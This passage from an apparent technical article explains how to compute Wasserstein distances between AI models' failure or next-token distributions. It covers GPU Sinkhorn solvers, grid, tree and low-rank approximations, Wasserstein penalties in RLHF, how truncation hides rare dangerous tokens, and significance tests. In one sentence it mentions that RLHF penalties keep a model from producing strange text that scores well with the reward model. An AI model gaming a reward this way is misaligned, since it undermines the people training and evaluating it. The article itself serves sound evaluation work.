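Qiu's cuRegOT keeps the table but needs fewer iterations. Sinkhorn updates the dual variables without using the curvature of the function it optimises. cuRegOT estimates that curvature from the largest entries of the current plan, so it can take larger steps in better directions. Part of this calculation has to run on the CPU, so the solver repeats it only every tenth iteration and runs ordinary Sinkhorn steps on the GPU in between. Qiu tested it on an Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada with tables of up to 6,400 by 4,800, and on sets of 5,000 photographs. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a largest cost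 of 1, it converged faster than the Sinkhorn solvers in almost every test, and its lead grew as $\varepsilon$ shrank. Qiu plots the times but does not tabulate them.

Xu and Ma drop the fixed regularization. Their method, Bregman Douglas–Rachford splitting, rescales rows and columns as Sinkhorn does, but multiplies the kernel by the current plan at every iteration. After $k$ iterations with step size $\eta$, the plan has the form

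$$\pi(i,j) = a(i)\,e^{-k\,c(i,j)/\eta}\,b(j),$$

which is a Sinkhorn plan with $\varepsilon = \eta/k$. The regularization fades as the algorithm runs, so the target is the exact distance.

The solver also checks its own answer. From the current row prices it computes the highest column prices that satisfy $f(i) + g(j) \le c(i,j)$ for every pair, namely

$$g(j) = \min_i \big(c(i,j) - f(i)\big).$$

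These dual variables give a lower bound on the transport cost. The solver stops when the plan's row totals are nearly right and its cost is within a set tolerance of the bound. A tester can make the same comparison after an ordinary Sinkhorn run. For the two identical distributions above, the lower bound is 0 and the plan cost is 0.119, so the true distance could be zero.

On an 80 GB A100, with costs scaled to a maximum of 1 and a tolerance of 0.0001, the version that stores the table solved image problems with 16,384 points in 2.3 to 5.3 seconds, depending on the ground cost. Sinkhorn solvers took 12 to 21 seconds and were less accurate. Problems with 65,536 points took 57 to 101 seconds, and none of the rival solvers that store the table could run them. Xu and Ma acknowledge that nobody fully understands when the method converges, and Ma has constructed a 72-by-12 problem on which it never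 converges from one starting point. The lower bound offers some protection, since a run that fails to converge would not pass the check.

### Saving memory without saving work

| Solver | Stores the cost table | Main saving | Distance computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashSinkhorn | No | Memory, and time per iteration | Entropic |
| cuRegOT | Yes | Number of iterations | Entropic |
| Douglas–Rachford, stored costs | Yes | Memory for the plan while iterating, and time to reach high accuracy | Exact, within a tolerance |
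| Douglas–Rachford, costs from coordinates | No | Memory | Exact, within a tolerance |

A solver that does not store the table has to recompute every entry in every iteration. Xu and Ma's two general-purpose versions both solved problems with 65,536 points, but both failed at the next size, 262,144, which is close to the number of tokens in a large vocabulary. The version that stores the table would have needed 550 GB of memory. The version that recomputes the entries from coordinates had enough memory but exceeded the 30-minute limit.

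The same arithmetic applies to FlashSinkhorn. With 256,000 points instead of 10,000, each iteration covers about 655 times as many pairs. If the 5,000 iterations that took 19 seconds were still enough, the run would take about three and a half hours, and a Sinkhorn divergence would take more than ten hours. That may be acceptable for a single comparison of two models, but it is far too slow for comparing their next-token distributions at thousands of positions in a text, unless the tester can exploit structure in the transport costs or discard most of the pairs.

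## Making large action sets tractable

Action sets grow quickly when testers combine factors. A test with $k$ factors at $m$ levels each has $m^k$ combinations. At five levels each, darkness alone gives 5 actions, darkness and rotation give 25, and six factors give $5^6 = 15{,}625$. Ten factors give 9.8 million actions, and the table of ground costs between them would fill about 760 terabytes. Text gives even larger sets, since a model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens can write more than $10^{108}$ different sequences of 20 tokens, which is too many to list.

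The tester can sometimes shrink the problem without changing the answer by leaving out the transport plan's rows and columns for actions with zero probability. If one model has 200 observed failures and the other has 300, the plan has at most 200 rows and 300 columns, or 60,000 entries, however many actions the grid contains. This reduction works for every order $p$.

For $p = 1$, the tester can also cancel the probability that the two distributions share, because the dual formula depends only on $P - Q$. In the darkness example, $P - Q_2$ is 0.4 at level 3, −0.4 at level 0 and zero elsewhere. The table shrinks from 25 entries to one, and the distance is $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$, as before. For $p = 2$, cancelling gives the wrong answer, because the best plan moves some of the shared probability.

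Neither step helps much when both distributions cover the whole set, as a language model's next-token probabilities do. The tester then has to use structure in the ground cost or accept an approximation.

### Neighbour links on a grid

Suppose the ground distance adds up over the factors, as it did for darkness and rotation:

$$d(i,j) = \sum_k d_k(i_k, j_k).$$

If the levels of each factor lie on a line, the distance between two combinations is the length of the shortest path that changes one factor by one level at a time. The tester therefore needs only the links between neighbouring combinations. Each factor has four links between adjacent levels for each of the $5^5 = 3{,}125$ settings of the other five factors. That makes 12,500 links per factor and 75,000 in total, compared with 244 million pairs of combinations.

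The unknowns are now flows. Let $F(i,j)$ be the probability that travels along the link from $i$ to $j$, and let $w(i,j)$ be the length of the link. Then

$$W_1(P,Q) = \min_{F \ge 0} \sum_{\text{links}} w(i,j)\,F(i,j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j F(i,j) - \sum_j F(j,i) = P(i) - Q(i).$$

The constraint requires each combination to send out exactly its surplus. Since probability can travel either way along a link, there are 150,000 unknowns.

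The minimum-cost flow gives the exact Wasserstein distance. Sending each unit of probability along a shortest path to its destination turns any transport plan into a flow of the same cost. Conversely, any flow can be split into paths from combinations with a surplus of probability to combinations with a deficit. No path is shorter than the ground distance between its ends, so no flow has a lower cost than the best transport plan.

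The same argument works for any network whose ground distance is the shortest-path length. *Robust Sublinear Convergence Rates for Iterative Bregman Projections* (Peyré, 2026) reviews the exact solvers for such networks, including the network simplex method, and adds an approximate Sinkhorn-style solver that suits GPUs. The bound on the approximate solver's running time is proportional to the number of links and to the inverse fourth power of the permitted error, so halving the error can take 16 times the work. With 75,000 links, an exact solver is the better choice.

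Unequal steps change only the lengths of the links. An unordered factor such as colour needs a link between every pair of its levels, so it needs ten links instead of four. If all six factors were unordered, the grid would have 187,500 links.

The method fails if the ground distance is not a sum of separate distances for each factor. Two conditions that differ by one level in each of two factors are 2 apart along the links, but 1.41 apart in a straight line. With six factors, the additive distance is between 1 and $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$ times the straight-line distance, so $W_1$ can also be up to 2.45 times as large under the additive distance. Interactions between factors are harder to handle. If rotation hardly affects recognition in daylight but ruins it in the dark, no sum of separate distances for rotation and lighting describes which conditions are alike.

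The neighbour network also fails for $p = 2$, because squared distances don't add up along a walk. Auricchio, Gualandi and colleagues (2018), in *Computing Kantorovich-Wasserstein Distances on d-dimensional histograms using (d+1)-partite graphs*, get round this by stacking copies of the grid. Between one copy and the next, probability may change its level in one factor only, by any number of steps. Six factors need seven copies, and each combination has five links to the next copy, so there are

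$$6 \times 5 \times 15{,}625 = 468{,}750$$

links. A squared straight-line distance is a sum of one squared difference per factor, and a path through the copies pays each of these once. The result is therefore exactly $W_2^2$. The construction works for any cost that is a sum over factors, including a handmade table for each factor.

### Separable Sinkhorn kernels

The same structure speeds up the Sinkhorn algorithm. If the cost $c(i,j)$ is a sum over factors, the kernel is a product:

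$$K(i,j) = e^{-c(i,j)/\varepsilon} = \prod_{k=1}^{6} K_k(i_k, j_k).$$

Each $K_k$ is a 5-by-5 table, so the program stores 150 numbers where the full kernel has 244 million. The slow part of each Sinkhorn update is computing the sum $\sum_j K(i,j)\,v(j)$ for every $i$. The program can do this by applying the small tables in turn, summing over the levels of the first factor, then those of the second, and so on. Each of the six rounds takes five multiplications per combination, so the whole pass takes 468,750, about 520 times fewer than with the full kernel. The textbook by Peyré gives the general count as $d\,q^{d+1}$ for $d$ factors with $q$ levels each. Ten five-level factors would need about 490 million multiplications per pass, which a GPU can manage.

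Peyré and Cuturi stress that this evaluation of the kernel is exact. It gives the same result as ordinary Sinkhorn, including the bias from $\varepsilon$. The trick also works when the computation is done in logarithms, as a small $\varepsilon$ requires. *DrainSinkhorn* (2026), which describes a GPU solver, replaces one large log-sum-exp with a nested pair, one for each axis. On a 16-by-16 grid, this reduces an update from 65,536 terms to 8,192.

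The cost per unit of probability is additive for $W_1$ with the additive distance and for $W_2$ with the straight-line distance, but not for $W_1$ with the straight-line distance or $W_2$ with the additive one. Both grid methods also include every combination in the computation, even the empty ones. With only 200 observed failures per model, a plain table of the 40,000 pairwise costs is smaller and simpler.

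### Trees and slices

If the ground distance has no grid structure, the tester can replace it with a distance on a tree, for which $W_1$ has the closed formula given earlier. The formula is exact for the tree, so all the error comes from replacing the original distance. *An Empirical Study of Self-supervised Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2023) shows that the result depends greatly on the tree's shape. For example, a tree in which every outcome hangs directly from the root gives only total variation.

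The quadtree is a standard choice for points with coordinates. *Learning Ultrametric Trees for Optimal Transport Regression* (2022) explains that the algorithm places a box around all the points at a random offset and keeps halving it along every dimension until each box contains one point. Computing the distance then takes linear time.

A tree can put near neighbours in different branches, which makes them look too far apart. For example, eight points in a row, numbered 0 to 7, can be split into halves, quarters and single points, with each link half as long as the width of the box below it. Points 0 and 1 are then 1 apart, which is correct, but points 3 and 4 are 7 apart because the first split separates them. Random offsets spread this error around but don't remove it. Averaged over the offsets, two adjacent points are 4 apart in a row of eight and 11 apart in a row of 1,024. This growth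 is logarithmic, and *Wasserstein distance and metric trees* (Mathey-Prevot and Valette, 2021) gives the same order as a general limit: for any metric on $n$ points, suitable random trees distort the Wasserstein distance by a factor of at most order $\log n$.

*Approximating 1-Wasserstein Distance with Trees* (2022) reduces the error by fitting the lengths of the links to the chosen ground distance. It also proves that for any two distributions, some tree gives $W_1$ exactly. But that tree may differ from pair to pair, so the proof doesn't provide a single tree for a series of model comparisons. A tree distance that is off by a factor of two or three can easily reverse the ranking of two fine-tuned models.

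Sliced distances replace the tree with many lines. The program projects all the points onto a random direction, computes the one-dimensional distance by sorting, and repeats this for many directions. The sliced distance is the average of the results, and the max-sliced distance uses the direction that gives the largest result. For $p > 1$, the sliced distance averages the $p$-th powers of the results and then takes the $p$-th root. *Inference for Projection-Based Wasserstein Distances on Finite Spaces* (Okano and Imaizumi, 2022) defines both distances for finite sets of outcomes.

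Projection never moves two points further apart, so both versions are lower bounds on the Wasserstein distance. In many dimensions these bounds can be very low, so two models with a large Wasserstein distance can have a tiny sliced distance. If all the probability moves a distance of 1 in the same direction, the sliced $W_1$ is 0.64 on average in two dimensions and 0.025 in 1,024, because most directions are nearly at right angles to the move. Multiplying by a constant wouldn't correct the gap in general, because it also depends on how the two distributions differ. *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (2026) proves that both versions become exponentially coarser than the Wasserstein distance as the dimension grows.

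In exchange, sliced distances are easier to estimate from samples. The same paper notes that the sampling error of the max-sliced distance shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the dimension, whereas the rate for the ordinary distance gets worse as the dimension grows. Okano and Imaizumi add that projecting onto the most revealing directions works well when two distributions differ in only a few dimensions. Sliced distances are therefore more useful for detecting a difference between two sets of embedded outputs than for measuring its size. They need coordinates, so they cannot use a handmade table of costs.

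### Low-rank plans and subsampling

A low-rank plan sends all probability through a small number $r$ of hubs:

$$\pi(i,j) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \frac{A(i,k)\,B(j,k)}{g(k)},$$

where $A(i,k)$ is the probability that goes from $i$ to hub $k$, $B(j,k)$ is the probability that goes from hub $k$ to $j$, and $g(k)$ is the total passing through the hub. For 256,000 tokens and 100 hubs, $A$ and $B$ have 51 million entries together, where the full plan has 65.5 billion. However, the program also has to multiply by the cost table. *Low-Rank Sinkhorn Factorization* (2021) shows that the work per step is linear in the number of outcomes only if that table factors too. A squared straight-line distance does so exactly, and other distances do so approximately.

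Every low-rank plan is a valid plan, so it can overestimate the true distance but never underestimate it. The overestimate is largest when the two models are almost the same, which is often the case that matters most to a tester. The best plan between identical distributions leaves everything in place, which is impossible if many outcomes have to share a few hubs. With one hub, the only valid plan is $P(i)\,Q(j)$. If each model's failures are spread evenly over the five darkness levels, that plan moves probability an average of 1.6 levels, although the true distance is 0.

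Subsampling applies the exact method to smaller distributions. Sommerfeld, Schrieber and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Transport*, draw a small random sample from each distribution, compute the exact distance between the samples, repeat this several times and average the results. They prove error bounds that do not depend on the size of the full problem in many important cases, including images. In their experiments, a very good approximation took several orders of magnitude less time than the full calculation.

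Subsampling also works when nobody can list all the possible outcomes. Comparing a thousand replies from each of two chatbots takes a table of a million distances, however many replies are possible. But samples from identical distributions differ by chance. Suppose half of each model's failures happen by day and half by night, and the ground distance between day and night is 1. Two samples of 100 failures, one from each model, will then be about 0.056 apart on average, even though the true distance is zero. Averaging over more repeats makes this figure steadier, but only larger samples bring it closer to zero.

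### Skipping distant pairs

Another way to reduce computation is to cap the ground distance at $T$, using $\min(d, T)$, so that every move longer than $T$ costs $T$. The flow network then needs direct links only between outcomes closer than $T$, plus one hub at a distance of $T/2$ from every outcome for all other moves. For $p = 1$, the result is exact for the capped distance, but the cap discards information about long moves. *Transportation Distances on the Circle and Applications* (2009) discusses a version by Pele and Werman with $T = 2$, in which a move to a neighbouring bin costs 1 and any other move costs 2. With many bins, that distance is often very close to a multiple of total variation.

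*FlashSinkhorn 2* (Ye, Lim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original cost function and skips pairs of points that hardly affect the answer. This works because, when $\varepsilon$ is fairly small, the entropic plan puts nearly all its probability on nearby pairs. The solver groups neighbouring points into cells and solves the much smaller problem between the cells' centres. It then transfers the resulting dual potentials to the original points and checks a random sample of row and column totals. If the errors are too large, it continues with the original points but skips any pair of blocks whose contribution is provably negligible. Altogether, the skipped probability is at most a quarter of the error that the user allows in the row or column totals.

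FlashSinkhorn 2 took 15 seconds on an A100 to compare two sets of 2.1 million clustered points. The original FlashSinkhorn ran for 312 seconds and still missed the target accuracy. In a test with a million points, the new solver kept only 6.3% of the block pairs, and without skipping the rest it ran eight times slower. Ye and colleagues also compared two sets of 134 million particles from a cosmological simulation, which is $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ pairs, in under two and a half hours.

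These results hold only for squared straight-line distances in at most three dimensions. In more dimensions, each point has too many close neighbors. On a grid with unit spacing, a ball of radius three contains about 110 points in three dimensions and about 3,800 in six. FlashSinkhorn 2 therefore suits data such as the positions of simulated crashes, but not a six-factor grid or text embeddings.

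*SinkSLOT* (Hsieh, Kundu et al., 2026) chooses the pairs by slicing, which also works in many dimensions. Projecting the two sets of points onto a random direction gives a one-dimensional matching between them. SinkSLOT repeats this for several directions and runs Sinkhorn only on the pairs that appear in at least one matching. With $N$ points in each set and $L$ directions, there are at most $L(2N - 1)$ pairs instead of $N^2$.

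Hsieh and colleagues tested SinkSLOT with 10,000 points per set on an Nvidia H100. On points in 64 dimensions, SinkSLOT came within 10% of the exact transport cost 11 times as fast as FlashSinkhorn, and within 1% of it 2.8 times as fast. On two-dimensional rings, it came within 1% of the exact cost 36 times as fast. When the two distributions are identical, every direction matches each point with itself, so SinkSLOT returns exactly zero without the correction the Sinkhorn divergence needs.

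SinkSLOT is approximate because it uses only pairs that at least one direction suggested. If the best plan uses any other pair, lowering $\varepsilon$ eventually stops reducing the error, and only adding directions can reduce it further. Once the iterations converge, the result is still a valid plan, so its transport cost is an upper bound on the true distance. A max-sliced distance with the same ground cost gives a lower bound, though the two bounds may be far apart when there are many dimensions.

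### Wasserstein Policy Regularization

A language model's next-token distribution has hundreds of thousands of outcomes, and a single reply involves hundreds of such distributions. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method for computing Wasserstein penalties at this scale. It applies the method to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to write replies that score well with a reward model. This training normally includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, to keep the new model from producing strange text that scores well. The penalty is usually a KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions.

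Na and colleagues explain their objection to KL with a picture of a small cat and a vocabulary of four words: cat, kitten, dog and table. When asked what is in the picture, the reference model puts most of its probability on "cat". One trained model gives "kitten" the highest probability, and another gives it to "table". Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same for both changes, and KL diverges because the distributions hardly overlap. A Wasserstein distance with a suitable ground cost is smaller for the change to "kitten" than for the change to "table".

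For the ground cost, they use the straight-line distance between the reference model's embeddings of the tokens. The objective is the reward minus $\beta$ times the entropic transport cost at every position in the reply. To turn this into a penalty on individual tokens, they use the dual. In the notation of the previous section, the price of token $i$ is

$$\varphi(i) = \varepsilon \log u(i),$$

where $u(i)$ is the row scaling that Sinkhorn finds. The price says how fast the transport cost rises as the new model puts more probability on token $i$. Training subtracts $\beta\,\varphi(i)$ from the reward whenever the model writes that token. (The paper prints this formula with a minus sign, which contradicts its own definition of $u$ and would reward the model for drifting. The experiments probably used the correct sign, because the Wasserstein penalties had a correlation of 0.917 with the KL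 penalties.)

Two truncations make the calculation tractable. Before training, the program finds the 512 nearest neighbours of each token and forbids moves to any other token. This reduces the cost table for 256,000 tokens from 524 GB to 12.8 GB. At each position, the program keeps the 128 most probable tokens of each model and the token that was written, and combines the remaining probability into one dummy token. Each transport problem therefore has at most $128 + 128 + 1 + 1 = 258$ points.

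A thousand training steps of the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B on four A100 GPUs took 4.59 hours, 2.5% longer than the 4.48 hours with KL. Computing the penalties took about 0.4 seconds per step, for up to 65,536 token positions. Peak memory on a single GPU rose from 64 to 79 GB.

Na and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two replies was better, in five rounds of 50 prompts. Against the model trained with KL, the Wasserstein model won 60.8% of comparisons on summaries of Reddit posts and 61.6% on dialogue. The best of the other penalties won 54.0% and 56.4%. With 250 judgements, the standard error of a win rate is about three percentage points, so the lead over KL on Gemma-2B is probably real. The 53.2% win rate on the larger Gemma-7B could be due to chance if it comes from the same number of judgements. The Wasserstein model solved 8.8% of programming problems at the first attempt, compared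 with 8.3% for the KL model.

The ablations show how much the result depends on the settings. Each row changes one setting for the summaries on Gemma-2B.

| Setting | Win rate against KL |
|---|---|
| Default: 512 neighbours, top 128 tokens, $\lambda = 100$, 10 Sinkhorn iterations | 60.8% |
| Cosine distance as ground cost | 64.4% |
| 256 neighbours | 57.2% |
| Top 64 tokens | 52.8% |
| Top 256 tokens | 58.4% |
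| $\lambda = 10$ | 55.2% |
| $\lambda = 50$ | 56.4% |
| $\lambda = 200$ | 61.2% |
| 5 Sinkhorn iterations | 32.8% |
| 30 Sinkhorn iterations | 53.6% |

Five iterations are clearly too few. Using 30 iterations instead of 10 solves the transport problem more accurately, but the win rate fell by seven points. The drop may be noise, but if it isn't, some of the benefit comes from something other than an accurate distance. Using the embeddings of the larger Gemma-7B for the ground cost for Gemma-2B didn't help either, and gave a win rate of 55.6%.

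The drop at $\lambda = 10$ occurs because a small $\lambda$ makes the transport plan too soft, which weakens the influence of similarity between tokens. The paper's appendix gives this explanation, but the main text wrongly attributes the drop to overly sharp plans. The paper defines the entropic term as the plan's entropy multiplied by $1/\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is $1/\varepsilon$. Lowering $\lambda$ from 100 to 10 therefore raises $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.1 and spreads the plan out.

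Wasserstein Policy Regularization is a training penalty, not a method for auditing models. Training uses the dual variable for each generated token, which is defined only up to a constant, and doesn't need the distance itself. In the evaluation, GPT-4 chose the replies it preferred, judging dialogue only on helpfulness. No experiment tested whether the trained models were less likely to produce harmful text, so a low penalty is not evidence that a model is safe.

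### What truncation does to rare tokens

An auditor could still use the two truncations to compare next-token distributions, but the truncations can hide changes that matter for safety. Lumping the tail into one dummy token makes the distance ignore any shift of probability within the tail. Suppose the top 128 tokens carry 99% of the probability in both models. Fine-tuning raises the probability of one dangerous tail token from one in ten million to one in ten thousand, and harmless tail tokens lose the same amount. The dummy token has a probability of 1% before and after, so the shift doesn't affect the truncated distance. If the dangerous token has the same chance at every position in a 500-token reply, it now appears in about 5% of replies, up from 0.005%.

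Na and colleagues always keep the token that the model wrote, but this adds little protection against the problem. During training, the model writes only tokens from its 50 most probable, and these are nearly always among the 128 anyway. A token further down the list never appears in training, so neither the reward nor the penalty acts on it directly. It can still appear later if a user samples from the full distribution.

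The error from lumping has a simple bound. Let $t_P$ and $t_Q$ be the tail probabilities of the two models, and put the dummy at a distance of $D/2$ from every token, where $D$ is the diameter. Moving a tail to the dummy costs $t_P\,D/2$ or $t_Q\,D/2$, so by the triangle inequality the truncated $W_1$ differs from the true one by at most

$$(t_P + t_Q)\,\frac{D}{2}.$$

If both tails are 1% and the embeddings have length 1, then $D$ is at most 2 and the error is at most 0.02. An auditor can compute this bound at every position and keep more tokens where it is too large.

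Forbidding moves beyond the 512 nearest neighbours has no such bound. If too much probability shifts between groups of tokens that have no links between them, no valid plan exists, because the row and column totals cannot both be correct. Training can tolerate this by stopping after a fixed number of iterations, but an audit that did the same would report a distance computed from an invalid plan. Capping the distance at $T$ avoids the problem because it still allows distant moves, counting each at the maximum distance $T$.

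However, $W_1$ is a poor way to detect rare tokens under any truncation rule. Even over the full vocabulary, the dangerous token in the example adds at most $0.0001\,D$ to the distance. An auditor who knows which tokens or phrases are dangerous should list them in advance, keep them out of the dummy, and report their probabilities under both models separately from $W_1$.

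## Testing whether a difference is more than sampling noise

Most of the distances so far have been between known distributions. In practice, a tester usually has two lists of observed failures, and the distance between them is almost never zero, even when the same model produced both.

Suppose a test has 100 unordered actions with a ground distance of 1 between any two, and a model's failures are equally likely to come from any of them. The tester collects 100 failures from this model and 100 from an exact copy. By chance, each list misses about 37 of the 100 actions, and the two lists miss different ones. The expected Wasserstein distance between the lists is about 0.52, although the true distance between the models is 0. A tester unaware of this might report that the models differ in about half of their failures.

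### Why the estimate is too high

The dual formula explains the upward bias. Write $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$ for the shares of failures in the two samples. For a scoring $f$ chosen in advance, the gap between the samples' average scores is correct on average. But $W_1$ uses whichever permitted scoring gives the largest gap in these particular samples, so it includes chance differences as well as real ones:

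$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_1(\hat P,\hat Q)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_f \sum_i f(i)\big(\hat P(i)-\hat Q(i)\big)\Big] \ \ge\ \max_f \sum_i f(i)\big(P(i)-Q(i)\big) = W_1(P,Q).$$

In *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, Papp and Sherlock (2022) point out that this bias is most harmful when the two distributions are similar, because it does not shrink to zero along with the true distance.

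In the example with unordered actions, the expected distance is about $\sqrt{(n-1)/(\pi N)}$ for $n$ equally likely actions and $N$ failures per model, once $N$ is several times $n$. $N$ is the number of failures, not tests, so a model that fails in 0.1% of runs has an $N$ of only about 10 after 10,000 runs.

| Runs per model at a 0.1% failure rate | Failures per model | Expected distance between identical models |
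|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.056 |

The bias is smaller when there are few outcomes and most chance differences are between neighbouring outcomes. If two identical models have the failure distribution $P$ from the darkness example, the expected $W_1$ is 0.12 levels with 100 failures from each model and 0.36 levels with 10 from each. The true distance between $P$ and $Q_1$ is 0.4, only slightly larger than the 0.36 expected by chance.

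One remedy is to measure the noise and subtract it. The tester collects two samples from model A and one from model B, all of the same size, and subtracts the distance between the two A samples from the distance between the A and B samples. If those distances are 0.52 and 0.60, the estimate is 0.08. Papp and Sherlock prove that, if the samples are independent, the estimate is on average no larger than the true distance, so 0.08 is more likely to be too low than too high. They also prove an upper bound for squared $W_2$, but it requires one distribution to be more spread out than the other in a strict sense, which they expect testers can rarely verify.

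*UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models imitate random draws, estimates the noise from the data already collected. It pools the two samples, splits the pool into random halves 999 times, and subtracts the average distance between the halves from the measured distance. This works well for similar distributions but subtracts too much for very different ones. Suppose model A's 100 failures are all at darkness level 0 and model B's 100 are all at level 4. The distance is 4, with no noise, but random halves of the pooled failures are about 0.23 apart on average, so the corrected distance is 3.77.

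### The limit law for finite sets

Sommerfeld and Munk worked out how the estimated distance behaves in large samples when the set of outcomes is finite. If the two models have the same distribution $P$ and the samples contain $N$ and $M$ failures, then

$$\Big(\frac{NM}{N+M}\Big)^{\frac{1}{2p}}\, W_p(\hat P,\hat Q)\ \Rightarrow\ \Big(\max_f \sum_i f(i)\,G(i)\Big)^{\frac1p},$$

where the arrow means that the distribution of the left side approaches that of the right. The maximum is over scorings with $f(i) - f(j) \le d(i,j)^p$ for every pair. The $G(i)$ are normal random variables with mean 0, variance $P(i)(1-P(i))$ and covariance $-P(i)P(j)$, which describe the chance errors in the observed shares.

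For $p = 1$ the noise shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, and for $p = 2$ as $N^{-1/4}$. If the two distributions differ, the error instead shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$ for every $p$. The number of outcomes affects the size of the right-hand side but does not change these rates.

The tester can use this law as a test by estimating $P$ from the pooled failures, drawing $G$ thousands of times, solving the linear program for each draw and checking how often the result exceeds the observed value. On a line or a tree, a simple sum replaces the linear program. Sommerfeld and Munk tested the approximation in simulations on grids of 9, 25 and 100 points and found it good even for small samples.

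They also tested whether real fingerprints differ from computer-generated ones, using pairs of ridge features sorted into 100 bins. The difference was highly significant. The test assumes independent observations, so they used each feature in at most one pair, which left 1,917 pairs from real prints and 1,437 from synthetic ones. Several failures recorded from one simulated drive are not independent either, so a tester could keep one failure per drive.

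Testing whether two distributions are equal is less useful when everyone expects some difference. Sommerfeld and Munk compared the bacteria in 12 stool samples, four from each of three people. Because samples from the same person usually differ significantly, the two researchers used the version of the law for unequal distributions to put confidence intervals around all 66 distances. Samples from the same person were significantly closer than samples from different people. A tester could use the same method to check whether the difference between a new model and the old one is larger than the difference between two training runs of the old one.

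### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The bootstrap is a popular way to get confidence intervals without a limit law. The tester draws $N$ failures with replacement from each model's $N$ observed failures, recomputes the distance, and repeats this thousands of times. Sommerfeld and Munk show that this procedure is inconsistent for the Wasserstein distance, meaning that it can give the wrong spread for the estimated distance however large the samples are.

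The cause is a kink in $W_1$, like the one in the absolute value function at zero. Suppose failures happen either by day or by night, with a ground distance of 1 between the two. $W_1$ is then $|a - b|$, where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of the two models' failures that happen by day. If the models are identical, the true distance is 0, so the estimate can be too high but never too low. But if the observed shares differ by 0.05, the bootstrap treats 0.05 as the true distance. Its resampled distances fall on both sides of 0.05, which wrongly suggests that the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. More data doesn't help, because the observed difference and the bootstrap's spread shrink at the same rate.

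Resampling also adds noise of its own. In the example with 100 unordered actions, the resampled distances average about 0.68, even further from the true value of 0 than the original 0.52.

The kink can matter even when the distributions differ. On the darkness scale, $W_1$ adds up the absolute gaps between cumulative shares, and each term in that sum has a kink where the gap is zero. $P$ and $Q_1$ have equal cumulative shares at levels 1 and 3, so the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable for them too.

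The $m$-out-of-$n$ bootstrap avoids the problem by resampling fewer failures than the tester observed. Its purpose is valid inference, whereas the subsampling described earlier saves computation. Let $D$ be the true $W_1$ and $\hat D$ the $W_1$ observed with $N$ failures from each model. The tester resamples $k$ failures from each model's $N$ and computes their distance, $D^*$. If $k$ grows with $N$ but $k/N$ shrinks to zero, the distribution of $\sqrt{k}\,(D^* - \hat D)$ approaches that of $\sqrt{N}\,(\hat D - D)$. The errors in the observed shares are then small compared with the resampling noise, so the bootstrap reproduces the kink's effect.

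If $a$ and $b$ are now the 2.5% and 97.5% points of $D^* - \hat D$, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true distance is

$$\hat D - b\sqrt{k/N} \quad\text{to}\quad \hat D - a\sqrt{k/N}.$$

Sommerfeld and Munk leave open how to choose $k$, so it is sensible to try several values and report whether the interval changes. Okano and Imaizumi prove that the same method works for sliced distances on finite sets.

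### Slow rates in embedding spaces

The $N^{-1/2}$ rate does not apply to text embeddings, where nearly every reply is a new point. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) reviews and extends the theory of how fast a sample approaches the continuous distribution it came from.

| Outcomes | Typical $W_1$ error | Extra data needed to halve it |
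|---|---|---|
| Finite set | $N^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Uniform on a square | $N^{-1/2}(\log N)^{1/2}$ | slightly more than 4 times |
| Continuous, $d > 2$ dimensions | $N^{-1/d}$ | $2^d$ times |

In 10 dimensions, halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data. For squared $W_2$ in five or more dimensions, the error shrinks at the rate $N^{-2/d}$, and Papp and Sherlock note that no estimator can converge faster without further assumptions about the distributions.

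The finite and continuous rates are closely related. For $n$ points in $d > 2$ dimensions, Sommerfeld and colleagues prove a bound on the $W_1$ error that is proportional to

$$\frac{n^{1/2 - 1/d}}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

For a fixed number of points $n$, the error shrinks quickly as the sample size $N$ grows, though it is larger when $n$ is larger. If $n$ grows with the sample so that $n = N$, the bound becomes $N^{-1/d}$, which is the slow rate again.

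With real embeddings, the sampling error may shrink faster than the number of dimensions suggests. Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is about 2 if the points lie near a curved surface. They also show that the error can fall quickly at first and slowly later. For example, if the replies form a few tight clusters, a small sample is enough to estimate each cluster's share, and the error falls slowly only once it is about the width of a cluster.

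The estimated distance provably varies little around its average, even when that average is far too high. A tester can therefore detect a difference in an embedding space by comparing the estimate with a baseline that has the same bias, even when the true distance is hard to estimate.

### A permutation test, step by step

A permutation test estimates how large a distance chance alone would produce, without requiring the distance's limiting distribution. If two models have the same failure distribution, the labels A and B are interchangeable, so the tester can shuffle them across the failures and recompute the distance each time.

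1. Choose the ground cost and the order $p$ before looking at the results.
2. Compute the distance $W_{\text{obs}}$ between the $N$ failures of model A and the $M$ failures of model B.
3. Pool all $N + M$ failures, shuffle them, and deal them into two groups of $N$ and $M$.
4. Compute the distance between the two groups.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 $B$ times, for example 9,999 times.
6. Compute the p-value,
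$$\text{p-value} = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled distances} \ge W_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}.$$

The test is one-sided, because only a large distance is evidence of a difference. It is valid for any ground cost and sample size, because if the models were identical, the observed distance would have the same upward bias as the distances computed from shuffled data.

The distance between the ten failures from $P$ and the ten from $Q_2$ listed in the first section is 1.2. Of the 184,756 ways to split these 20 failures into two groups of ten, 7.0% give a distance at least as large, so the p-value is 0.07, and even this large shift is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. For ten failures each from $P$ and $Q_1$, the p-value is 0.59. With 100 failures each in the same proportions, the p-value is below 0.001 for both comparisons.

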